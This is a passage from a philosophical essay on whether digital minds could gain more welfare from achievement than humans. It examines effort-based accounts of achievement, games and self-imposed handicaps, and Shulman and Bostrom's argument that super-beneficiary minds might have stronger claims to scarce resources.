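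A mind that can search only slightly further than human researchers can still achieve a great deal, because if a cure for a disease lies just beyond their reach, it gets the whole cure. But the number of steps rises so steeply with the size of a problem that it is hard to choose a goal of the right size. For a mind with a million trillion steps to spend, 59 parcels take 58 per cent of its capacity, 56 take only 7 per cent, and fewer than 50 take less than a tenth of 1 per cent, while 60 are impossible. Someone who designs puzzles can aim for that narrow range, but a mind that picks an unsolved problem in mathematics or medicine usually can't tell beforehand whether the solution will take a moment or more time than it has.

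### Hard problems and long ones

A task can use a lot of a mind's capacity without being hard in an interesting way. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At one move a second, a person could finish 20 disks in about 12 days without sleep. At a million moves a second, a digital mind could finish 40 disks in about 13 days. But once the mind knows a simple rule, those trillion moves take only patience. On every other turn, it moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and on the turns in between, it makes the only legal move with a different disk.

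In a passage that von Kriegstein quotes, Portmore says that doing easy sums without a calculator is "just more tedious", not more difficult. Accounts of achievement disagree about whether tedium counts. A mind that spent half its capacity on the Tower of Hanoi would get full credit for a 50 per cent effort by von Kriegstein's formula, and a great deal of credit on Keller's view, if computing counts as effort. It would get none on Bradford's account unless the effort was intense, and little on Hurka's because the moves are so alike.

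The hard part of a problem may be finding a better method, as the parcels show. Instead of trying every selection, a solver can divide the parcels into two equal groups, list the possible weights from each, and look for a pair of weights that add up to a tonne. This takes roughly 2 to the power of *n*/2 steps, so a trillion steps would be enough for nearly 80 parcels rather than 39. The method adds about twice as many parcels as a millionfold speed-up would. Thinking of it is an intellectual achievement in a way that trying every selection is not, even if trying them all takes a billion times as many steps.

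Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, discusses the need for new ideas in a series of blog posts called Fun Theory. One of them, *Complex Novelty* (2008), considers Peer, a digital mind in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who changes his own desires so that he is delighted to make table legs on a lathe. Yudkowsky objects that carving the 162,329th leg teaches Peer nothing he hasn't learned from the others. He contrasts this with someone who sees a Rubik's Cube for the first time and has to work out how to solve it. *In Praise of Boredom* describes novelty as something one can learn that earlier insights don't already cover.

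By that standard, a mind needs an endless supply of problems that old methods can't solve, not just longer versions of old problems. *Complex Novelty* also discusses the Busy Beaver problem, which comes close to guaranteeing this supply. The problem is to find the longest time that a program of a given size can run before stopping. Anyone who knew this number for every size could tell whether any program will ever stop, by running it for that long and seeing whether it was still going. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can settle that question for all programs. So no single method can find all the Busy Beaver numbers either, and a mind that kept looking for them would eventually need new methods.

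A particular mind isn't guaranteed to keep finding suitable challenges. With a fixed amount of memory, it can hold only so many ideas and might reach a limit it can never pass. If it adds memory, it can go further, but problems that used to stretch it become easy. To keep achieving, it would have to go on learning and growing. Enjoyment may not require such growth. Bostrom, in a passage that Scott Alexander's *Book Review* quotes, suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

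### Games and unnecessary obstacles

The useful problems that remain may not be the right difficulty for a very capable mind, so it may have to make its own challenges. People already do this when they play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Suits's full definition has three conditions, which Hurka sets out in his half of *Games and the Good*. The player pursues a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. And the player accepts those rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would gladly use the machine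 if he had one. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits's remark that introducing needless obstacles looks irrational everywhere except in games, where it is essential.

Suits also imagined a Utopia in which people have everything they need and can order a house by telepathy. One character builds houses by carpentry anyway, because it takes more skill. Suits concludes that playing games would be everyone's main activity in Utopia and is therefore the supreme good. Hurka accepts only that playing games is one good among several. Bradford's push-button utopia supports a similarly modest conclusion, that people would look for difficulty even without a practical need for it.

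Hurka gives two reasons for thinking games are good. The first is that good games are difficult. Rules alone don't ensure this. The rules of rock, paper, scissors make winning harder by preventing players from waiting to see each other's throw, but winning still takes hardly any skill. Golf requires players to combine power, accuracy and judgement over a long sequence of shots. The second reason is that if difficulty is good, it is also good to love it for its own sake. Golfers don't wish they could use their hands, to take an example from a New Statesman (2019) essay on Suits. A professional who plays only for the money is still playing golf, but misses this second good.

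Hurka's view implies that a digital mind could gain something from a game it invented, such as proving known theorems without the usual lemmas. It would gain more if it welcomed the restriction. A mind whose developer forced the restriction on it would be more like the farmer.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) applies similar ideas to a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom worries less about the loss of paid work than about what he calls deep redundancy. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and machines could edit knowledge directly into their brains, so even exercise and study would be pointless as means to an end. One of Bostrom's answers is "artificial purpose". In an interview, *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), he explains that people could choose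 arbitrary goals that include limits on how they may be reached. Climbers already treat Everest this way, although a helicopter could take them up.

These people can avoid a shortcut by declining someone else's help, as the climber declines the helicopter. For a very capable digital mind, the shortcut may be its own ability. A golfer who doesn't pick up the ball still swings as well as she can, but a mind that makes its work harder by thinking less well gives up some of the ability it would use in the task.

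### A mind that handicaps itself

Dunkle describes a writer who injects capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, under his skin before writing an essay. This makes the essay harder to write. If difficulty makes an achievement more valuable, the injection seems to have improved the writer's achievement, which is hard to believe.

Dunkle reports that Bradford has two replies. One is that achievement isn't the only thing that matters, so the writer can have excellent reasons to avoid the pain. The other is that the pain will tend to make him write less competently, which reduces the value of his achievement. These replies cover most cases, but Dunkle points out that if the writer is tough enough to work just as competently in pain, Bradford's account still implies that the injection gave him a better achievement.

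On Dunkle's own account, the injection adds nothing unless the writer's competitors commonly do the same. He defends that exception by pointing to games. Baseball's rules are arbitrary too, yet they make hitting a double an achievement, and the value of hitting one would change if the rules made it harder or easier.

This answer depends on how we describe what the writer is doing. If he is writing an essay, his competitors are ordinary essayists, few of whom would be in pain. But if we say he is playing a game called writing in pain, all his competitors would find it hard. Dunkle can't insist that a game must already have many players, because then the first person to play golf would have achieved nothing. By Suits's definition, the writer might be playing a game, provided he accepts the pain because it makes that activity possible. So the definition of a game doesn't explain what is wrong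 with the injection.

A better explanation is that the pain makes the task harder without requiring the writer to do it better, as numb fingers would for a weightlifter. Hurka raises a similar puzzle about physical difficulty. People admire weightlifters and boxers, who rely partly on brute strength, but not the winners of pie-eating contests. He suggests that physical difficulty may count only when it accompanies challenges to reason, or that weightlifting and boxing may have had longer to acquire traditions than pie-eating contests have.

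A chess grandmaster who wants a closer match against a club player could start without her queen or stay awake all night beforehand. Both would make winning harder, but playing without her queen gives her a harder chess problem that takes more of her skill to solve, while losing sleep leaves the problem the same and reduces the skill she brings to it.

We can use the same test for a digital mind that handicaps itself.

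| What the mind does to itself | What changes | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at half speed with no deadline | It does the same reasoning over twice the clock time | Someone who plays a film in slow motion |
| Runs at half speed against a clock | It has to manage with half as many steps | A chess player in a faster form of the game |
| Interrupts itself at random | It does the same reasoning despite distractions | The writer in pain |
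| Refuses to use a known lemma | It has to find another proof | The golfer |

A mind that only slows itself down is usually unlike both the golfer and the writer, because its task has not become harder. It takes the same steps and may notice no difference. Its percentage effort could still rise under von Kriegstein's formula, as it could if the mind moved to a smaller computer, but this seems to be a fault in the formula. But if the slower speed forces the mind to find a cleverer method to finish in time, it is like the golfer.

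Forgetting is a harder case. Alexander discusses Bostrom's brief suggestion of "utopia-free zones", where people could climb without hope of rescue, and wonders whether people might also have knowledge erased and their intelligence reduced before entering. A mind that erased its memory of a proof would have to do the reasoning again to rediscover it, so the second discovery could test its ability as fully as the first. If it also made itself less intelligent, it would be more like the grandmaster who skips sleep. If it erased the proof every morning, it would spend its life repeating one discovery. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of repetition in Peer's case, although for this mind each repetition would seem new.

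Competition might give digital minds a less artificial way to find difficulty. A league could give every competitor the same computing power, much as motor-racing officials limit engines, so that each would have to use it better than the others to win. Alexander doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge of the competitors. He thinks a weightlifting contest would be dull if a computer could predict exactly how much each athlete would lift after a year of perfect training, and that the richest would win if athletes had robot bodies. An equal limit on hardware would address the advantage of wealth, though not differences in design. Predicting the result would spoil the suspense, but it wouldn't make the weight any easier to lift.

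None of this gives a mind a reason to make useful work harder. If it could cure a disease in a second, taking a year would leave patients ill just so that it could achieve more. As Bradford points out, achievement isn't the only value, and here the patients' health outweighs it. In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines game players using one program to get past obstacles that another programmer worked to put in. He suggests that people should want technology to remove low-quality work to make room for more high-quality work. For a very capable mind, that would mean doing useful things the easiest way and looking for difficulty elsewhere.

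### Whether the goal has to be worthwhile

If a mind does all its useful work easily, the goals that stretch it may be trivial. Views of achievement differ on whether to treat curing a disease, winning a chess tournament, and counting every blade of grass on a very large lawn alike when they are equally hard for that mind.

| View | What the mind gains from a trivial but hard goal |
|---|---|
| Bradford | As much essential value as from an equally hard and equally competent cure |
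| Keller | As much as from any goal that takes the same productive effort |
| Hurka | Value for the difficulty, but less than from an equally difficult cure |
| Scanlon | Nothing, unless the goal is rational |
| Aristotle, as Hurka reads him | No more than the goal itself is worth |

Aristotle distinguished activities that aim at something beyond themselves, such as driving to Toronto (Hurka's example), from those that are complete at every moment, such as contemplation. He thought an activity of the first kind could be worth no more than its goal. On that view, a difficult game is nearly worthless, because it doesn't matter whether a ball is in a hole. Hurka contrasts this with what he calls a modern view, on which an activity can need a goal and still get its value from the process. He finds this view in Marx, who thought people would still want to work when they no longer had to produce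 anything, and in Nietzsche, who admired people for organising their lives around one aim, whatever it was.

The modern view explains why people admire hard work towards a trivial goal such as a personal best. Von Kriegstein notes that such projects can still mean giving up too many other opportunities. That worry almost disappears in Suits's Utopia, where nothing else needs doing. A digital mind that could play while it did its useful work would be in a similar position. Counting blades of grass remains a problem, though. If the mind's trivial goal is also dull, it seems to gain only the satisfaction of finishing, which is a different good from achievement. Hurka's account can explain this, because counting grass is repetitive and a chess tournament is not. Bradford's account can't if both activities take the same intense effort and competence.

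Hurka also thinks a worthwhile goal makes an achievement better in itself, as well as more useful. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends his life working to preserve Venice. Parfit thinks this person's life went better if Venice survives after his death because of his work than if the city is destroyed. Hurka's formal account already gives some credit for reaching any final goal, but he thinks reaching a good one has further value. This is why he ranks Nelson Mandela's achievements above those of Tiger Woods and Garry Kasparov. He doesn't say how large the extra value is, so his view leaves open whether a mind that could only play games would miss a little or a great deal.

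Bad goals raise a separate problem. Genocide can take immense planning, but few people would say that its difficulty makes it better. Hurka thinks the issue is complex, but notes that someone troubled by it can value difficulty only in activities with good or neutral aims. Difficulty in games would then still have value, but a mind could not gain achievement value by doing great harm in an intricate way.

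The middle position seems the most plausible. Winning a chess tournament can be a real achievement even though the goal is trivial, but liberating a country is a greater achievement than winning an equally hard tournament. If the middle position is right, a very capable mind could always recover some of the value that easy work lacks by choosing harder games. To recover all of it, it would need hard goals that are also worth reaching.

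### Worthwhile work after the urgent problems

There is now plenty of useful work that would stretch any mind, but little might be left if digital minds succeeded at most of it. Hurka points out that people in Suits's Utopia could play at farming or medicine by going through all the steps that farmers and doctors take now. But if anyone could produce food or cure a disease by pushing a button, nobody would eat or recover because of the players' work, so the game would lack the good of bringing about something valuable that wouldn't otherwise exist. Hurka accepts this loss in utopia and compares it to G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. Such a world isn't worse overall for lacking it, since nobody should want suffering to continue so that others can relieve it.

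Bostrom thinks some purposes would survive because they depend on who does a thing as well as on the result. If someone wants a friend to do something herself, and the friend cares about that wish, no machine can do it for her. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him for Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if a friend had an AI write it. Similarly, a community that had robots perform its rituals might not count as having continued its traditions. Bostrom compares subtler reasons for action, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to stars hidden by daylight, and thinks they would matter more once urgent needs no longer took priority.

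These purposes could give a digital mind something worthwhile to do, but not necessarily something hard. If a friend wanted the mind to write the speech, it could do so in a moment. For the work to be hard as well, somebody would have to want the mind itself to do something near its limit. In Alexander's example, one person arranges this by pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. He finds this gimmicky. A more serious objection is that the climber can do some good only because her friend has put his own happiness at risk. If we counted that as fully worthwhile work, a firefighter could improve her life by getting a friend to set fire to his own house so that she could put it out.

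Even care for other people might become redundant. In an interview with The Independent, Bostrom says parents could conceivably harm their children slightly whenever they did some of the parenting themselves, because machines would do it better. A digital mind might be the better carer only until a newer system replaced it. The value that the child placed on having this particular parent or companion would remain, and it may be considerable.

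Bostrom also considers whether a life could be meaningful without producing anything of value. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that brings some about. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough, and that a solved world would offer more chances to do it. He adds that pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning. Hammerton objects that we can't tell whether they would without an account of how to weigh these goods. Appreciating a cathedral is still different from building one, so a life spent in appreciation might be excellent but would not restore the good of achievement.

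Inquiry is the most promising source of goals that are both hard and worth reaching. In Alexander's account, Bostrom's utopians have already discovered all the worthwhile science, or can't go further without a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. Mathematics can't run out this way, because there will always be solvable problems that take more time or new methods. If knowledge is good in itself, solving them could be worthwhile even when the answers have no use. Alexander also mentions politics, since people in a solved world would still disagree about questions such as whether to rescue a climber who had renounced rescue. A very capable mind might list the arguments easily but still struggle to find an arrangement that everyone affected could accept.

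Some hard questions aren't worth answering. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem supplies endless hard questions, but most of their answers would tell us only how certain programs behave when given their own text. The best problems in mathematics connect many other results, and nobody has shown that the supply of such problems is endless too. If it isn't, a mind that keeps working at its limit will eventually have to choose between hard games and hard questions whose answers are of little interest.

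## Whether achievement gives digital minds stronger claims to resources

Shulman and Bostrom's remark about super-achievers belongs to a larger argument about scarce resources. They list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, which turn resources into welfare with superhuman efficiency. Achievement is one of several goods that they discuss under a single item on that list. Taken by itself, it supports the following argument:

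1. Achievement is good for the achiever.
2. Digital minds could have far more achievement than people can.
3. They could have it at a lower cost in resources.
4. When resources are scarce, whoever would gain more welfare from them has, other things being equal, a stronger claim to them.
5. So digital minds could have stronger claims to scarce resources than people, because of what they would achieve.

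### More achievement and cheaper achievement

A mind can have better achievements, or more of them, without gaining more from each dollar spent on it. Suppose a digital mind completes a project a thousand times as valuable as the mathematician's proof, using a thousand times the resources. It has gained no more per dollar than she has. The same goes for a mind that lives for ten thousand years, proves a theorem every year and costs as much to support each year as a person. A simple mind that is extremely cheap to run, however, could achieve less in its whole life than she does in a month and still be a super-beneficiary.

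A claim to more resources also depends on what they would add. On Bradford's account, they may add little. Hirji observes that on this account it is nearly always up to the agent whether she tries hard enough to achieve something, and that hardship only gives her more opportunities to exercise her will. Other capacities depend more on circumstances. Hirji mentions a craftsman who can't get supplies, a cellist with a faulty instrument, and a scientist who fails to find a cure because a jealous colleague has contaminated her samples. However hard they try, they can't do what they are capable of. So Hirji's account explains more easily than Bradford's why someone might need resources to achieve things. For a digital mind, the difference between the two accounts is smaller, because extra hardware could increase how much effort it can make.

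### What a unit of effort costs

Whether a digital mind needs fewer resources than a person to benefit equally from achievement depends on how we measure effort. Suppose a person put 5,000 units of effort into a proof over 100 days, half of her capacity over that time. If effort should be measured as a share of capacity, as von Kriegstein holds, a mind with a thousand times her capacity must exert 5,000,000 units to get the same benefit from its effort.

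Suppose the person's food, housing and other needs cost one dollar per unit of effort she puts into the proof, so the proof costs $5,000.

| Cost of one unit of the mind's effort | Cost of the 5,000,000-unit goal | The mind's efficiency compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5,000,000 | One thousandth |
| 1 cent | $50,000 | One tenth |
| 0.1 cent | $5,000 | Equal |
| 0.01 cent | $500 | Ten times |

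The mind is more efficient only if a unit of its effort costs less than a thousandth of what a unit costs the person. In general:

**The mind's relative efficiency = how many times cheaper its effort is ÷ how many times greater its capacity is**

Extra capacity therefore makes achievement more expensive. If engineers double the mind's capacity and each unit of effort costs the same as before, the mind has to spend twice as much to use half its capacity. A mind with only the person's capacity, whose effort costs 0.1 cent a unit, could use half of it for $5. A thousand of these smaller minds could have one achievement each for the price of the large mind's one.

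Shulman and Bostrom ask a similar question about the size of minds in general. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources they need as minds get larger, building vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare. If it grows faster, building a few giant minds would be better. On the percentage view, the benefit from effort doesn't grow with capacity at all, so this view favours the smallest minds that can achieve anything.

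Nobody knows what a unit of a digital mind's effort would cost, or even whether it could be measured on the same scale as human effort. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that digital minds will need less income than people to sustain a given standard of living. David Mathers (2022) replies in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary for Arb Research, that they give little argument for this beyond the falling price of hardware. Even if he is too sceptical, being cheap to sustain would not by itself give digital minds a stronger claim to resources. A mind with a thousand times a person's capacity might cost a hundredth as much per unit of effort and still get only a tenth as much from each dollar as the person does.

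### How the accounts compare

The other accounts give different results. In the table, the large mind again has a thousand times the person's capacity and pays 0.1 cent per unit of effort, so its 5,000,000-unit goal costs as much as her proof.

| Account | What the extra capacity does for one achievement | What the mind gains per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Bradford: intense effort | Makes it up to a thousand times as valuable, if the effort is intense enough | Up to a thousand times as much as the person |
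| Keller: absolute effort | Makes it up to a thousand times as valuable | Up to a thousand times as much, even if the work is undemanding |
| Von Kriegstein: percentage effort | Adds nothing to the part of its value that comes from effort | The same as the person |
| Hirji: testing a limit | Adds nothing, because the limit rises too | About the same, if the cost of working near the limit grows with capacity |
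| Dunkle: competitors' effort | Adds a great deal if the competitors are mathematicians, and little if they are equally capable minds | A great deal or almost nothing, depending on the competitors |
| Hurka: complexity | Allows plans with more goals | More, unless the value of a plan levels off |

The results for Bradford and Keller assume that a thousand times the effort is a thousand times as good, which is the most favourable assumption for the digital mind. Even then, the mind is efficient only because its effort is cheap. If its effort cost a dollar a unit, as the person's does, it would gain exactly as much per dollar as she does. And a mind with only her capacity, whose effort cost 0.1 cent a unit, would be as efficient as the larger one, provided that it could work intensely enough to satisfy Bradford. So on the accounts that measure effort, capacity by itself never makes a mind a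 super-beneficiary, and at best does no harm.

Hurka's account is the most promising for super-achievers, because larger plans give more value per goal. By his counting rule, the three-layer proof gives about 2.4 units per goal and the twenty-layer plan gives 19. If every goal costs the same to reach, the larger plan costs about 150,000 times as much and gives nearly eight times as much value per dollar. This advantage is real but tiny compared with the million-fold difference in total value.

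If the value of a plan levels off, the advantage disappears. In the earlier example with an upper bound of 100, the three-layer plan gives about 2.1 per goal and the twenty-layer plan only about 0.0001. A mind that wanted the most achievement from its resources would then complete a great many modest projects instead of elaborate ones. People can carry out modest projects too, so the mind would have an advantage only if it used fewer resources to do them.

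The competition account creates a further problem for claims to resources. If digital minds compete mainly with each other, giving one of them more hardware may help it do things the others would find hard. But if all of them get more hardware, their typical tasks get harder along with their best ones, so they might use far more energy and gain hardly any more achievement value.

### Speed, endurance, long life and numbers

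The cost calculation treats a mind with greater capacity as one that can put more effort into a single task, but capacity can also come from speed. Suppose a digital mind thinks just as the person does but a thousand times faster, so that it experiences 100 days of work in 2.4 hours. If its deadlines are set in experienced time, it can spend 5,000 units on a proof, half of what it has, and then start another. In 100 calendar days it could finish a thousand proofs, each as demanding for it as hers was for her. At 0.1 cent a unit, each proof would cost $5.

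Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than people, and that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from extra life. They also expect that doubling a mind's speed would at first take about twice as much hardware, and more than that near the limits of technology. So a faster mind wouldn't produce each proof more cheaply, but it could spend a large budget without quickly running out of ways to benefit. Unlike a rich person, a rich digital mind could buy a second year of experience within the same calendar year.

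Endurance can reduce the resources needed for each achievement. A person needs food and shelter all day even if she can think hard for only five hours, and other people have to raise and teach her before she can prove anything. A digital mind that worked day and night would need less upkeep for each hour of hard thinking. Its developers could also copy a trained mind instead of training another, and a mind that lived for centuries could spread the cost of its training over more achievements.

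These advantages remain even if only the share of capacity matters, but they are not specific to achievement. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. If each of those months contained as much achievement as a month of the person's life, the same energy would produce 120 times as much achievement. It would also produce 120 times as much pleasure, friendship and knowledge if the months were as good as hers in those respects too. The claim to the energy would be just as strong if achievement were not a welfare good, provided the other goods took equally little energy.

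### Whether many achievements add up

A fast mind's thousand proofs are worth a thousand times as much as a single proof only if achievements add up within a life. They may not if an achievement has to stand out in the achiever's life, an idea that von Kriegstein traces to Bradford's book and rejects. On that view, a mind that proved theorems all day could have very few achievements, since hardly any of its proofs would stand out.

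Von Kriegstein tests this idea by imagining that he and the mathematician John Nash each prove the same simple theorem. Nash works more easily but makes a false start, while von Kriegstein happens to find the right approach at once, so the proof takes them equal effort. It stands out in von Kriegstein's life but is routine in Nash's. Von Kriegstein may be happier about it because he expected a harder struggle or now thinks he is more gifted than he realised, while Nash may have grown used to such successes. Von Kriegstein argues that these facts affect how much each appreciates the proof, but don't make it a greater achievement for him than for Nash.

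This seems right, and copying makes the rarity requirement look worse. One mind could prove a thousand theorems, or a thousand copies could each prove one and then shut down. The proofs and the work would be the same, but a proof would stand out only in the copies' lives, because each copy did nothing else. A rarity requirement would therefore favour a thousand brief lives over one long one, simply because each brief life contained so little.

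Appreciation could still affect welfare through pleasure. If an achievement benefits someone partly because she enjoys it, a mind that grew used to success would gain less each time. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could weaken the mechanisms that make people bored with repeated pleasures, so a digital mind might enjoy its thousandth proof as much as its first.

Achievement is harder to assess when copies repeat the same success. Suppose a thousand copies each prove the same theorem without seeing the others' work. The world gains only one theorem, so any benefit that depends on producing something new seems to arise only once. But a student who proves a famous theorem by herself has achieved something, even though others proved it long ago. Likewise, if each copy is a separate individual that worked hard, each can have its own achievement.

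Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might instead count as another instance of the same person. The thousand proofs would then be more like repetitions within one life, and Hurka's doubts about the value of repetition would apply. Anyone claiming resources for the copies would first have to settle whether there are a thousand beneficiaries or one.

Achievement should also take up only so much of a life. Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't consider whether a mind that maximised one good would have little of the others, or whether balance is itself part of a good life. He also suggests that people move on to other goods because they get tired of one. A super-achiever whose motivation never flagged might have no reason to turn from achievement to friendship.

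Suppose a person's life contains 10 units of achievement and 10 of friendship, while a digital mind's contains 100 of achievement and 1 of friendship. If we add the goods, the mind's life is worth 101 and the person's 20. If we multiply them, which is one simple way to reward balance, each life is worth 100. A defender of super-achievers could reply that a fast enough mind has time for everything. But a mind that never loses interest in its projects would still need a reason other than boredom to leave them.

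### Whether the effort view favours less able minds

If greater ability makes a good more expensive, people who want more of that good seem to have a reason to prefer less ability. On the percentage view, a developer with $5,000 could give a single demanding achievement to one large mind or one achievement each to a thousand smaller minds. The view seems to imply that she should build the smaller minds, and that she would benefit an existing mind by reducing its ability until ordinary work became a struggle.

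Similar reasoning favours harder methods. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a scientist who looks for a cure for cancer while ignoring all previous research and refusing all funding. She succeeds, but several years later than she could have. If difficulty adds value, she has achieved more than a colleague who found the same cure using existing research and funding. Talent would also be a disadvantage, because it makes difficult things easier.

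Bradford accepts that the scientist's achievement is greater but replies, as she usually does, that other values, here the patients' health, can outweigh achievement. This explains why we condemn the scientist but admire someone who climbs a mountain without oxygen, since nobody is waiting for the climber to finish. In Wongsamut's version of this reply, people don't have to do everything the hardest way because their lives are limited and they also want knowledge and pleasure. That version is weaker for a digital mind that has plenty of time and no patients waiting.

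Wongsamut also argues that it can be right to make people more able even when this reduces the value of what they achieve. Climate change exposes some Indigenous Australians to severe heatwaves. If gene editing could help them withstand the heat, they would have less to overcome, and by Bradford's standard some of their achievements would be worth less. Wongsamut thinks the editing should be permissible anyway. By the same reasoning, we can say that a digital mind is usually better off with more ability, because of what it can know, enjoy and do for others, even if it loses some achievement value.

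But this reply is insufficient because it implies that making a mind less able would be good for it in one respect, although bad overall. That is hard to believe when the mind does the same work as before and merely finds it harder. Under von Kriegstein's rule about wasted effort, a mind gains nothing by padding its work, but a mind that engineers have made less able needs the extra steps, so they count towards its achievement.

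A defender can say instead that ability is a handicap only if the tasks stay the same. A gifted student isn't worse off for being gifted if her teachers give her harder problems, and a more capable mind can aim at the 5,000,000-unit goal. This is a good answer when resources are plentiful, but the argument about claims to resources assumes they are scarce. At 0.1 cent a unit, the larger goal costs $5,000 and the less capable mind's goal costs $5, so again, anyone who must choose which to fund has a reason to prefer the less capable mind.

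The best reply is that effort is only one of several things that make an achievement valuable, as von Kriegstein himself thinks. If ability or the quality of the result also counts, making a mind less able can reduce the value of what it achieves. But a very capable mind can then have better achievements than a person who tries equally hard, which restores part of the case for super-achievers. Giving effort less weight reduces the view's apparent reward for weakness, but it also loosens the limit on what capable minds can gain. Since it is so hard to believe that a mind benefits from becoming duller, effort can't be all that matters. The percentage calculation therefore weakens the argument for digital minds' claims without refuting it.

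### From efficiency to claims

Even if some digital minds were super-achievers, a large population of them wouldn't necessarily have a strong claim to resources because of its size. Mathers distinguishes two ways digital minds could outweigh people. An individual digital mind could get more welfare than any human from the same resources, or digital minds could together have more welfare than humans because there are more of them. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary by how efficiently an individual turns resources into welfare, but they begin their list of ways to create one with how fast digital minds can reproduce. Mathers allows that they may have put that discussion in the wrong place.

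The distinction matters when we decide how to spend a particular sum. Suppose a digital mind and a person each need $5,000 for the same achievement. A million such minds could together achieve far more than a thousand people, and a policy that affected all the minds might matter more than one that affected only the people. But a spare $5,000 would do as much good for one of the people as for one of the minds. The number of digital minds would be evidence that they use money efficiently only if each one were also cheap to create and support.

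Philosophers also disagree about whether efficiency creates a claim. Shulman and Bostrom say that once people were no longer useful, a simple utilitarian should give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if humanity perished as a result. Many other ethical views let people keep what they own and forbid others to take it. But Shulman and Bostrom think more widely accepted principles also create difficulties. If governments paid everyone the same basic income and digital minds multiplied, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If governments instead allocated money according to benefit, they might pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

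Mathers replies that treating people without discrimination doesn't require giving everyone the same amount. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this is unfair to those who don't receive them. If humans need more than digital minds do to survive, a government could pay them more.

An appeal to need could favor very capable minds. On the percentage view, such a mind needs a thousand times as much effort as a person to get the same benefit from achievement, so giving everyone equal achievement value might require giving it more resources. That seems wrong, partly because its need comes from its abilities and partly because achievement isn't urgent in the way that survival is. T. M. Scanlon made a similar point about a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may care more about the monument than about food, but other people don't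 necessarily have as strong a reason to help him build it as to feed him. Similarly, a digital mind's great project might add more to its life than a meal adds to a hungry person's, and the person could still have the stronger claim.

Views that give priority to the worse off also weaken the link between efficiency and claims. Suppose we value each individual's welfare by its square root, so that extra welfare counts for less the more someone already has. Raising a person's welfare from 25 to 26 adds about 0.1 to the total value. A digital mind whose welfare is already 10,000 would have to gain about 20 units to add as much. So the mind would have a stronger claim than the person only if it got more than about 20 times as much welfare from each dollar.

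Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that people might also find it more than 90 per cent as good as getting everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich. Mathers notes that they don't explain why, though they presumably think that extra wealth does little for people who already have plenty. This is plausible for many human achievements. A novelist needs time and a quiet room, and a thousand times as much money would not make her book a thousand times greater. It is less plausible for a physicist who needs an enormous particle accelerator.

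### Other goods on the list

Digital minds could have strong claims to resources even if achievement gives them none, because some other goods don't depend on effort. Knowledge is the clearest example, since someone who learns a fact without effort still knows it. A digital mind that came to understand all of physics in an afternoon would have as much of this good as a person who took a lifetime to do so. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such minds could also sustain more and deeper friendships than people can, by having loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history in a more efficient form. A person might question whether a friendship designed for efficiency was worth as much as her own, but her reason would not be that it had come too easily.

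As with achievement, people can disagree about whether the value of moral virtue depends on effort. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that starts life with extensive moral knowledge and always wants to do what is right. Aristotle would think better of this mind than of someone who has to fight her temptations, but an admirer of moral struggle might think it had done nothing to earn its goodness. This dispute doesn't extend to knowledge or pleasure, so a mind that could gain both using few resources might have a strong claim to energy and hardware even if it never found anything difficult.
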